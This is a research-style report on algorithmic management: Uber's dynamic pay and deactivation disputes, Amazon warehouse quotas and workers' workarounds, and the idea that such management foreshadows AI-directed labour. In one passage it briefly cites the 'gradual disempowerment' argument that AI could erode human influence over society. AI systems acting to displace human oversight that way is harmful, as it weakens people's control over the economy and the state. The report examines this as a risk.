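# Algorithmic Management as a Precedent for Human Work Under AI Direction

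## Algorithmic management and the claim that it foreshadows AI direction of work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what managers do: assign work, monitor and evaluate it, set pay, and discipline or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms could not run without it. (A platform here means a company whose app matches workers with paid tasks and sets the terms of their work.) Warehouses, hospitals, shops and offices use it too. Software has managed large numbers of people for more than a decade, and some writers treat their experience as early evidence about a future in which AI systems direct much of human labor. The strength of that evidence depends on what has happened to these workers and why.

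*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" and applied it to Uber and Lyft. A few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers because the app did most of the managing. An algorithm sent each ride request to a nearby driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it. A map showed drivers where fares were surging, to draw them to those areas. Passengers' ratings and the share of requests a driver accepted replaced performance reviews. Low scores could lead to deactivation, which closes a driver's account and ends the work as dismissal would.

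Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and found that they cooperated more readily when an assignment made sense to them. One driver declined a distant request because the app showed three other drivers much closer, and attributed the request to a system error. Another drove 17 miles to a pickup after working out that nobody else was nearer. The app explained neither assignment. The original definition of algorithmic management included both the algorithms and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support them, and these devices matter a good deal in determining what caused a worker's troubles.

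Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions, separates programs that follow fixed instructions (if a worker is within a mile of the client, send the request) from programs that learn patterns from data, whose decisions even their developers may struggle to explain. For a comparison with future AI, it matters more whether the software can hold a conversation. Both kinds therefore count here as rule-based systems, meaning management software that applies fixed rules, scores or optimization targets and cannot converse about them. A language-model manager is an AI agent, built on the technology behind chatbots, that instructs and evaluates workers in ordinary language. Nearly all research on algorithmic management so far concerns rule-based systems.

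### How far it has spread

The highest figures come from employers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 tools, from shift scheduling to software that tracks fatigue or sanctions poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers and tools that don't use AI. American firms stand out more for the number of tools they use, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15.

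Workers report much lower figures. Software automatically sets the working hours of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21%, according to *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Only 2% work under all four of the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that the survey reached over 70,000 workers. Its results are compatible with the OECD's, because the OECD counts a whole firm even if only one department uses a scheduling program, while the Joint Research Centre counts only people who say that a system sets their own hours or tasks. The workers' answers are therefore the better guide to how many people already take direction from software.

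Platforms control workers far more tightly. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) covers almost 4,000 people in 15 EU countries who work remotely through online platforms, as software developers, teachers or microtaskers (people who do very small paid tasks). Software tracked the time of 78% of them and monitored the screens of 53%. About 43% worked under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor performance. More than half of the software developers fell into this group, although the tradition of Taylorism (splitting work into small, standardized tasks) would suggest that tight control occurs mainly in routine jobs.

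The survey behind these numbers used a convenience sample, as Eurofound explains in a companion report, so the percentages may not hold for platform workers in general. Platform work is also still a small part of the labor market. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, 2.7% of respondents had earned anything from platforms in the previous year, and it was the main job for only about a fifth of platform workers.

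Employers are meanwhile starting to use AI to manage ordinary employees. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half of those surveyed distrusted it for that purpose.

### Six mechanisms of control

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and sorted employers' uses of algorithms into six mechanisms: two for directing workers, two for evaluating them and two for disciplining them.

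| Function | Mechanism | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Shows workers only some information, or blocks some actions | Upwork, a freelance marketplace, sent automatic warnings when words such as "Skype" or "email" appeared in a chat between worker and client, to keep their dealings on the platform |
| Direction | Recommending | Suggests the choice the employer prefers | Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that connects people in crisis with volunteer counselors, moved texts containing "ibuprofen" up the queue, because the word predicted a need for emergency aid far better than "suicide" did |
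| Evaluation | Recording | Collects detailed data on workers, often in real time | Handheld scanners in a warehouse logged lateness and fruitless searches, and alerted a manager when a worker's score stayed low |
| Evaluation | Rating | Turns feedback and other data into a score, or predicts future performance | Care.com, a marketplace for care work, gave more prominent profiles to workers with high star ratings who answered 75% of messages within a day |
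| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers who fall short and helps to recruit substitutes | Ride-hailing platforms could immediately deactivate drivers with low passenger ratings and acceptance rates |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives work, pay or points at once for approved behavior | One employer ran its sales floor as a basketball game on large screens, with warm leads as layups and cold calls as jump shots |

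"Replacing" is a slightly confusing label. It means swapping one worker for another, and no machine takes over the job.

Human bosses did all of these things before computers. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms changed the reach and speed of these practices and made them more opaque. A supervisor's appraisal might come months after the event, while a scanner can report a bad hour during the shift. Some of the results are plainly good. Crisis Text Line, for example, cut its response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. But the same features make it easy for an employer to know a great deal about workers who know very little about the system, and much of the worry about algorithmic management comes from this imbalance.

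### The argument from analogy

Eurofound calls professional work on online platforms a "test case" for traditional employment. An essay in Tech Policy Press treats automated management of this kind as a warning of what happens when it becomes too rigid. These are modest claims about workplaces that already exist. The claim that algorithmic management foreshadows AI direction of work in general is much bolder, and it has four steps:

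1. Workers whom software manages today have lost leverage and contestability, and many of them serve as the hands of a system that does the planning.
2. They lost these things because software took over the functions of a manager.
3. AI systems will take over the same functions for far more people.
4. Those people will therefore probably lose the same things.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe the predicted case fairly concretely in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to automate thinking before it automates physical work, with a phase of "AI-directed human labour" in between. Workers might wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they do, advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more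 productive workers, threefold from better-run organizations, and twofold from the many people who would move into manual jobs once there was no market for their mental work. Robots would then gradually take over the manual jobs too. Algorithmic management is useful as a precedent because all of this is a forecast, and nobody has yet observed the phase it describes.

Leverage is workers' power to win better terms because the other side would lose something if they refused or left. Kellogg and colleagues describe why many platform workers have little of it. On many online labor platforms there were three times as many contractors as clients, and a platform that treats its workers as interchangeable can often do without those who reject its terms. The same review notes that people with specialized skills may do better on platforms than before. So an oversupply of similar workers explains at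 least part of their weak leverage, and the algorithm makes it easy for platforms to use that oversupply. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure how AI direction would affect workers' leverage. Wages for physical labor might rise because the economy would need a great deal of it, but detailed instructions might also make workers interchangeable.

Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn the reason for a decision, challenge it before someone who can change it, and get it reversed. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, shows concretely what this would take. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), a platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation and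 a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

Those rights apply only to platform work. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the directive, the EU's AI Act and its data protection law together still do not cover some algorithmic management tools used in conventional jobs. The European Commission hopes to adopt a proposal on the subject, the Quality Jobs Act, in early December 2026. Legal rights may not be enough in any case, because an appeal to a manager is less useful when the manager cannot explain the decision either. In the OECD survey, 28% of the managers who used these tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

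The idea of humans as hands is that people carry out physical steps that software has planned. The review by Kellogg and colleagues gives a small, literal example from Amazon's warehouses. The company's storage algorithm put goods wherever there was space, so workers could not work out where an item was, and they had no way to find it if the system broke down. Amazon still needed people to walk to the shelves. This feature of the analogy is in tension with the first, because a system that depends on workers can be disrupted when they stop working.

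That tension is why subordination should be distinguished from displacement. Subordination means that people still work but under machine direction, while displacement means that machines replace their labor. A warehouse picker who walks wherever the scanner directs is subordinate to the software but can still strike, whereas a picker whose job has gone to a robot is displaced. Algorithmic management overwhelmingly involves subordination, so it provides little direct evidence about what happens to displaced workers.

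The distinction between subordinating workers and replacing them matters because writers on AI risk might apply these cases to a larger argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces the human participation that keeps those systems responsive to people. Because this argument depends mainly on replacement, evidence about subordination can support it only indirectly.

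### What would make the inference strong or weak

The argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim about cause. If workers lose leverage and the ability to contest decisions because software manages them, then more capable software managing more people should have a similar effect. But if the cause is that they are contractors without employment rights, or that the law lets a company close an account without giving reasons, then the precedent applies to AI direction only where similar contracts and laws do.

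There is already some evidence against a purely technological explanation. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of microtask platforms that offered similar work but organized it differently. Amazon Mechanical Turk set workers in open competition, so they had to be constantly on call, whereas CloudFactory organized the work more like an assembly line, which reduced competition and left people freer to choose their hours. Differences between countries are further evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the OECD survey that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law. The OECD is more cautious and lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them as possible reasons for low adoption. It seems unlikely that European firms use the software less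 because they cannot buy it.

The analogy would be stronger if the same losses appeared across different industries and legal systems, and among protected employees as well as contractors. It would be stronger still if the losses persisted when the software could explain its decisions. Many people complain that rule-based systems don't explain theirs. A language-model manager can at least answer a question, though its answer may be false and it may be unable to change the decision.

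### The choice of cases

Eight cases test the argument. Each bears on leverage, contestability or the role of humans as hands. They differ in the kind of software, the workers' legal status and who is responsible for the system, any of which might be a cause of the effects observed. Uber and Amazon's warehouses are the mature examples. California's Proposition 22 concerns the law that governs platform work. Two cases come from data work, in which people label images or record their own work for use in AI. The last three involve newer AI systems: RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks; Andon Market, a shop whose staff report to a language model; and experiments on whether people obey an AI supervisor.

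This deliberate selection leans toward places where researchers, courts or journalists have looked. The wider literature is also skewed. Most of what is known about algorithmic management comes from research on platforms, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*. The cases closest to the predicted future are also the smallest and newest. There are years of pay data and litigation on Uber, but only a single shop to study for the language-model manager.

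## Uber drivers: bargaining over pay and contesting dismissal

When Uber started in the UK, drivers could work out their pay for any trip. The fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, describes a London driver, Vladimir, who remembers putting the miles and minutes into a spreadsheet and getting the exact figure. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the rest of the country within months. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and Uber does not disclose all the factors behind them.

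The switch is useful for studying drivers' bargaining power because it changed the pay system while the work stayed the same. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' pay before and after the switch and asked drivers what they could no longer find out.

### How a driver loses leverage

Uber drivers bargain one trip at a time, and if a driver declines an offer, the app offers the trip to someone else. A refusal hurts Uber only if nobody nearby wants the trip, and when many drivers are idle, somebody usually does. Idle drivers cost Uber very little because it pays them only for carrying passengers and driving to pickups. Drivers also worry that refusing will hurt them later. One told Binns and colleagues that after rejecting two trips and hearing nothing, a driver naturally wonders whether the system is ignoring them, and accepts the next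 trip whether it suits them or not.

Drivers know much less than Uber about what a trip is worth. For years most of them had to accept a trip before learning where the passenger was going, which Rosenblat and Stark (2016) called "blind passenger acceptance" in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. Drivers now see more before they accept. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) dates the start of "Upfront Fares" in the US to February 2022, and one driver the organization interviewed described seeing both the destination and the pay in advance. Drivers in the UK also see their expected earnings first, so they can at least turn down trips that pay badly.

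But drivers can't see the passenger's fare. Uber removed it from the weekly earnings reports when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it bars drivers from asking passengers. Since December 2024 the app has shown Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of any single trip. A driver offered £32 doesn't know whether Uber will collect £40 or £64, and so can't tell how much more Uber could offer.

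Variable pay also makes it harder for drivers to act together. When Uber took a flat 25% commission, drivers could campaign for 20%. Now they have no single rate to campaign about, and two drivers who compare their pay can't easily tell whether one got a worse deal or a different trip.

Uber and the six other US platforms that Human Rights Watch studied also set pay rates unilaterally and give workers no way to negotiate them. A conventional employer usually has at least one manager to whom workers can complain about pay. When one British driver complained to Uber about the gap between a fare and the pay for it, the driver recalled being told that anyone who saw the upfront price and took the trip had accepted it.

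### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

To measure the change, Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers pooled the data that 258 drivers obtained through such requests, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The data came from Uber's own systems rather than from drivers' screenshots or memories. The researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp because Uber supplied no number that linked the two.

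Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts only the time drivers spend with a passenger or on the way to one. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time when a driver is logged in and available. The audit used both definitions.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting all available time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
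| Average hourly pay, counting only time on trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's paid time | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They exclude drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares the period from 2020 to early 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024, because a change in Uber's records left a one-year gap. That row excludes Uber's costs other than drivers' pay.

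Hourly pay fell by 3% for the time that Uber counts as work and by 14% for all the time drivers were available. Dividing pay per available hour by pay per working hour implies that paid jobs filled about 60% of drivers' available time before the change and 53% after it. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, and only a small part from lower pay per working hour. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber's recruitment of new drivers. If they are right, much of the fall in hourly pay comes from oversupply, which weakened workers' bargaining position long before apps existed.

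Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber's average share of fares can stay the same while drivers lose money. One driver, for example, asked a passenger what she had paid. She had paid £64, and the driver got £32. Under the old 25% commission, the driver would have received £48. Suppose the driver's next trip is a short one for £12 and Uber passes on the whole fare. (On some real trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger pays.) Uber's shares of the two fares are 50% and 0%, which average 25%, as before. But Uber has kept £32 of the £76 the passengers paid, or 42%, and the driver has £44 instead of £57. The audit found that Uber did tend to take a larger share of higher fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

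If the £64 trip took an hour, including the drive to the pickup, the driver earned £32 an hour by Uber's definition. Based on the averages in the table, drivers waited about 53 minutes for each paid hour after the change. Counting that waiting time lowers the driver's earnings to about £17 an hour before costs.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, with an R-squared of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). A model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, but one trained on 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well, with an R-squared of 0.89. The new system evidently has patterns that drivers may learn in time, although they have far fewer trips to learn from than the models were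 trained on.

Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said it did not recognize the figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said that its share, averaged over the week, had been stable for several years, which is compatible with the audit's finding of an unchanged mean. In a longer statement, quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said its UK drivers took home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. But that total doesn't show whether hourly pay rose, because there may have been more drivers working more hours.

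The audit covers only some of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and those who asked a campaigning nonprofit for help with their data may be unhappier than most. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed in the same period, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. They do attribute the new variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, which seems right, since a fixed commission can't vary. The drivers in the study had a legal status that gave them some employment rights, including a minimum wage, but those rights did not keep Uber's share fixed or let drivers see it.

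### Algorithmic wage discrimination

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same thing according to what each will pay. Dubal, a law professor, argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms apply this practice to wages, using detailed data to produce "unpredictable, variable, and personalized hourly pay". In a Marketplace interview, *How ride hail companies use data to pay drivers less* (2023), Dubal said that two people could do the same work in the same way at the same time for very different pay, because of what the company knows about them.

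In the most worrying version, the company would estimate a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay the worker will accept, and pay barely more. It could do this after enough offers, because it learns a little about the limit each time a driver takes or rejects one. Any employer might like to do this, but a human manager has to guess, and job applicants can bluff.

The dispute over pay extends to bonuses. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes Domingo, an Uber driver who was one trip short of the 96 that would earn a $100 bonus he had budgeted for. Some weeks Uber offered him no bonus while his friends got one. Dubal calls this "gamblification", because workers have to bet their time and fuel on payments they can't foresee. A San Francisco driver told Human Rights Watch about a choice of bonuses for four days' work: $150 for 50 trips, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. A driver at 60 trips near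 the deadline has a strong reason to take ten more at almost any fare.

Uber told NPR, in an interview segment published by WYSU (2023), that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and ignores their acceptance rates and trip histories when it sets fares. However, according to Uber's privacy notice, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, the company matches drivers with riders based partly on how likely the drivers are to accept, judging from their past behavior. In early 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

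These statements can all be true. Even if every trip had a set price that was the same for any driver, Uber could send the poorly paid trips to the drivers most likely to accept them. Drivers would then still earn different amounts because of what Uber knows about them, so a denial that covers only fares leaves much of Dubal's argument unanswered.

The data show that pay varies a lot and became less predictable, but they don't yet show that Uber tailors it to each driver's minimum. Kala (2025) points out a way to test this. If Uber infers from rejected offers that a driver holds out for more, then a switch to algorithmic pay should affect drivers who reject many trips differently from drivers who accept most of them. In the British audit, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that drivers who reject more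 offers would be paid more. But the difference was small, and it could also mean that drivers accept more when they receive better offers.

Managing people by app doesn't require secret, variable pay. Amazon Flex, which hires drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, pays a flat hourly rate of $18 to $25, depending on the place. Dubal told Marketplace that algorithmic wage discrimination would probably be illegal if the drivers were employees. This suggests that the secrecy and variation come from companies' choices and what the law permits at least as much as from the software.

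### From a fraud flag to an appeal

Deactivation often starts with a fraud flag. Uber's systems look for signs such as needless detours or drivers accepting trips they don't intend to complete. Uber then suspends the account while it investigates. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, Uber told the court that a specialist team examines each case and that two of its members must agree before the company closes an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement. This finding was crucial because the GDPR generally bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

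On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. The team worked in Kraków, and nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or given them a hearing, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. The court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also found no case in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and based its decision on the conversation. The rule that two people must agree therefore did not help Uber, because it had no evidence that either of them did more than confirm what the software had flagged.

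The court also upheld an appeal by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of one of the drivers' barristers. The Ola drivers had asked about the "fraud probability score" the company gave them, their earnings profiles and how it allocated trips.

After these victories, Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and roughly how much each one counted, so that drivers could challenge them, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union, ADCU. The court rejected Uber's argument that this would reveal trade secrets. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). By then more than two years had passed since the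 first judgment, even though the drivers had the support of a union and a nonprofit. Few people who have just lost their income can wait that long for an explanation.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, almost €825 million, for automated deactivations. The fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The events date from 2018 to 2022, which shows that even a successful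 complaint can take years to have an effect.

American workers can usually contest a deactivation only through the platform's own appeal process. They typically write through the app or by email to call-center staff who have little power to overturn a decision. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had been deactivated. A third of those 40 received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal. Nearly half said the platform eventually cleared them.

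Human Rights Watch takes this last figure as a sign of a high error rate. The survey did not use a random sample, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that platforms reverse some decisions. Workers lose income while they wait for a reversal. In November 2020 Favor, a delivery company in Texas, deactivated a worker, Lucy M., over a delivery it said she had not completed. She sent photographs and location data to prove that she had, and got her account back after a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

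Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told a worker called Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late, although screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the required online course instead of appealing because that seemed easier. Shipt then deactivated her for not taking the course, and she had to complete it twice more before the company reinstated her.

### What leverage remains

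Many drivers like the work nonetheless, and there is good evidence that its flexibility is one reason. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) used hour-by-hour records of when Uber drivers worked to estimate the lowest pay they would have accepted at different times. Drivers' gain from the job, measured as their actual pay minus that minimum, was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements. One author worked for Uber, and the data are older than upfront pay, but the result is plausible because people with children, classes or another job can earn money in hours that no ordinary employer would let them choose.

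Flexibility gives drivers some leverage too. If they would rather stay home on a wet Sunday night, Uber has to offer more to get cars on the road. But flexibility also weakens their position, because a driver who badly needs flexible hours and can't find them elsewhere will accept a larger pay cut before leaving.

Some people also prefer having no human boss. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of gig workers said wanting to be their own boss was a major reason they took the work. But the preference seems to depend on the decision being made. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee found that people thought software was as fair as a human manager at assigning tasks and scheduling, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Drivers may welcome an app that assigns their trips even if it is bad at determining whether someone committed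 fraud.

Cameron (2024) studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years and was surprised by how many found choice in the work. *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* attributes this to the many small decisions the app leaves to drivers, such as whether to accept a trip. Some drivers mostly followed the app's suggestions and others tried to manipulate it, but both groups came to see themselves as skilled and making their own choices. Cameron argues that this feeling wins drivers' cooperation and can hide the job's deeper problems. A driver who chooses well may earn more, but Uber writes the offers, and choosing well doesn't change the pay formula.

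Drivers have power over Uber when they log off together. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same time, several times a night. Because no cars appeared to be available, the price surged within a minute or two, and the drivers logged back in to get the higher fares. Möhlmann and Zalmanson had found drivers organizing similar log-offs in online forums two years earlier. These tactics work because Uber loses business when drivers log off, and they will keep working only as long as Uber can't send robotaxis instead.

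Airports are unusually good places for a coordinated log-off because drivers wait together and can see who is breaking the agreement, and Uber can't quickly bring in others. Elsewhere, drivers who stay online get the trips the others refuse. Log-offs are also less promising where Uber sets pay separately from fares, since a higher fare no longer guarantees more pay for the driver. Human Rights Watch found that campaigns by platform workers are hard to sustain without an established union's money and staff.

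Pooling data has proved more durable. Colorado now requires platforms to show drivers a ride's fare, distance and direction before they accept it, and Binns and colleagues credit FairFare, a project that analyzes drivers' pooled records, with some influence on that law. In Europe, Worker Info Exchange has moved from requesting data to suing over pay. The claim asks a Dutch court to stop Uber from setting pay and allocating trips by solely automated means, and to compensate drivers in seven countries, according to Stichting WIE International's summary, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* reports that some of those drivers say Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber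 faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

Figures from the claim may also help explain why drivers find it hard to stick together. Oxera, a consultancy that the claimants hired, estimated that two-thirds of the British drivers in its data lost income because of automated decisions, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data the proportion was 48%, so slightly more than half did not lose income. A pay cut for everyone would give all drivers the same grievance, but when pay varies, a driver who is doing well has little reason to log off in support of one who isn't.

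## Amazon warehouse quotas: whose authority the system carries

Amazon's warehouse workers differ from Uber drivers in two ways that help to test the analogy with future AI. Most of them are employees, so contractor status can't explain any problems they have. They also work in the same building as human managers, so they can complain face to face. Software still times their work almost second by second, and in 2019 The Verge published details of a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described the software as dismissing workers too. Amazon denied that the software did this. The dispute raises the more general question of whether management software has any authority of its own or only carries out the company's wishes.

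### From a scan to a warning

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes in detail how workers understand the system. Between 2020 and 2022, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. None was a manager, and Cheon did not observe the work inside a warehouse.

Almost everything in the building has a barcode, including each worker's badge. Workers scan their badges when they start, and the system links every later scan to them. A picker, who collects goods for orders, scans a container, a shelf location and the item. A stower, who puts new stock away, scans the item and the shelf. The system uses these scans to calculate the time between scans and the worker's *rate*, the number of items handled per hour.

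Workers said in online discussions that new pickers had to handle over 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and that the figure rose to 420 in peak season, or one every eight or nine seconds. A screen at the workstation shows the rate all day. One picker recalled that reaching 99.6% of the target counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

The system records "time off task" if a worker scans nothing for a set time, which the interviewees put at two to five minutes. The record can be wrong or unfair, because a worker's rate drops when a conveyor belt breaks down, and an awkward, heavy item counts the same as a chocolate bar. The rate calculation includes a 15-minute break, so workers have to speed up afterward to make up for it. Some jobs, such as restocking stations, produce no scans, and someone has to enter those hours by hand.

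After a long gap in activity, a manager asks the worker what happened before any penalty and can clear the record if the explanation is good enough. One worker who had to account for 20 minutes of inactivity said that managers sometimes believed such explanations and sometimes gave a verbal warning, which they could escalate. Another found that the system had logged an hour of her work as a break. Her managers believed her, and she considered herself lucky to be on decent terms with them.

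In one respect, workers' appeals here are far better than what Uber drivers have, because they take a minute and go to somebody who can change the record. But they depend on the goodwill of managers, who have targets of their own. One interviewee said that managers hid hours in the system to improve their own figures for output per hour. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers found managers more unpredictable than the software.

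### The Baltimore documents

The lawyer wrote to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that investigates unfair labor practices, after a worker complained about a dismissal. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), published in The Verge, reported on the letter, in which the lawyer stated that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one warehouse for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon put the number at roughly 300 full-time workers, according to Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, which reposted part of Lecher's report. The company also confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 people in Baltimore had "turned over" for reasons related to productivity, a phrase that might include some who quit. It added that dismissals had fallen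 over the previous two years, there and across North America.

In a passage that Technical.ly quotes, the lawyer said the system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* adds that managers asked workers every day about absences from their stations, including bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the system fired the worker.

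Amazon responded that supervisors could override the process. In a statement to KUOW, it also said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated anyone. The company said the lawyer had made a mistake and that it was trying to correct the record with the NLRB.

If a supervisor has to approve each dismissal, a human makes the decision. But if dismissals go ahead unless a supervisor steps in, the system still fires people automatically, even though supervisors can override it. It would help to know how often supervisors stopped a dismissal. If Amazon's account is right, its own lawyer misdescribed to a federal agency how the company fired people, and a picker who wanted to contest a dismissal would presumably have found the process at least as hard to understand.

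It is less clear how Amazon handles low productivity now. Cheon's interviewees described managers who reviewed idle time and chose whether to give a warning, which fits the company's account better than the lawyer's. But one also said that more than two hours off task meant "instant termination". The evidence on attendance is more recent. An NLRB case about a policy that Amazon revised in April 2024 describes a timekeeping system that automatically deducts absences from a worker's unpaid time off, whatever the reason, unless the worker is on approved leave. In a case from Staten Island, a union argued that a manager had caused a dismissal by manipulating a worker's time records, but the NLRB found that the evidence did not establish this.

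### Work games

Workers mostly respond to the system by tricking it. Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators competed to beat their quotas, a game they called "making out". Burawoy found that they played for the bonus pay but also because winning relieved the tedium. The game made them work harder for their employer, and Burawoy argued that by playing it they accepted its rules.

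Amazon warehouse workers have found clever ways to get around the system. Some pickers whose route was too spread out would log off for five minutes so that the system would reassign it, then log back in hoping for a better one. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. A stower with ten copies of a book would scan one copy ten times and then shelve the whole pile, which the system recorded as very fast work.

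Workers used other tricks to get a little rest. Friends at neighboring stations stowed an item for each other every two or three minutes so that neither appeared idle. Pickers going to the bathroom could open a menu on their screens that stopped the timer that had been running since their last scan.

Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks by how far the worker goes along with the system's goals. Most are "active consenting-resistance", in which workers deceive the software to meet the target. In "passive consenting-resistance", they quietly break a rule, for example by sitting on a heavy package because their stations have no chairs. In "non-consenting resistance", they avoid the work altogether, as some did by clocking in from elsewhere with a fake GPS location.

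The tricks don't change the target or the penalties for missing it. Some just shift the burden to another picker, who gets the bad route. If Amazon considers past performance when it sets targets, the tricks could even raise them. Cheon and Erickson doubt that the company will try to stop most of the tricks, because they help keep recorded productivity high.

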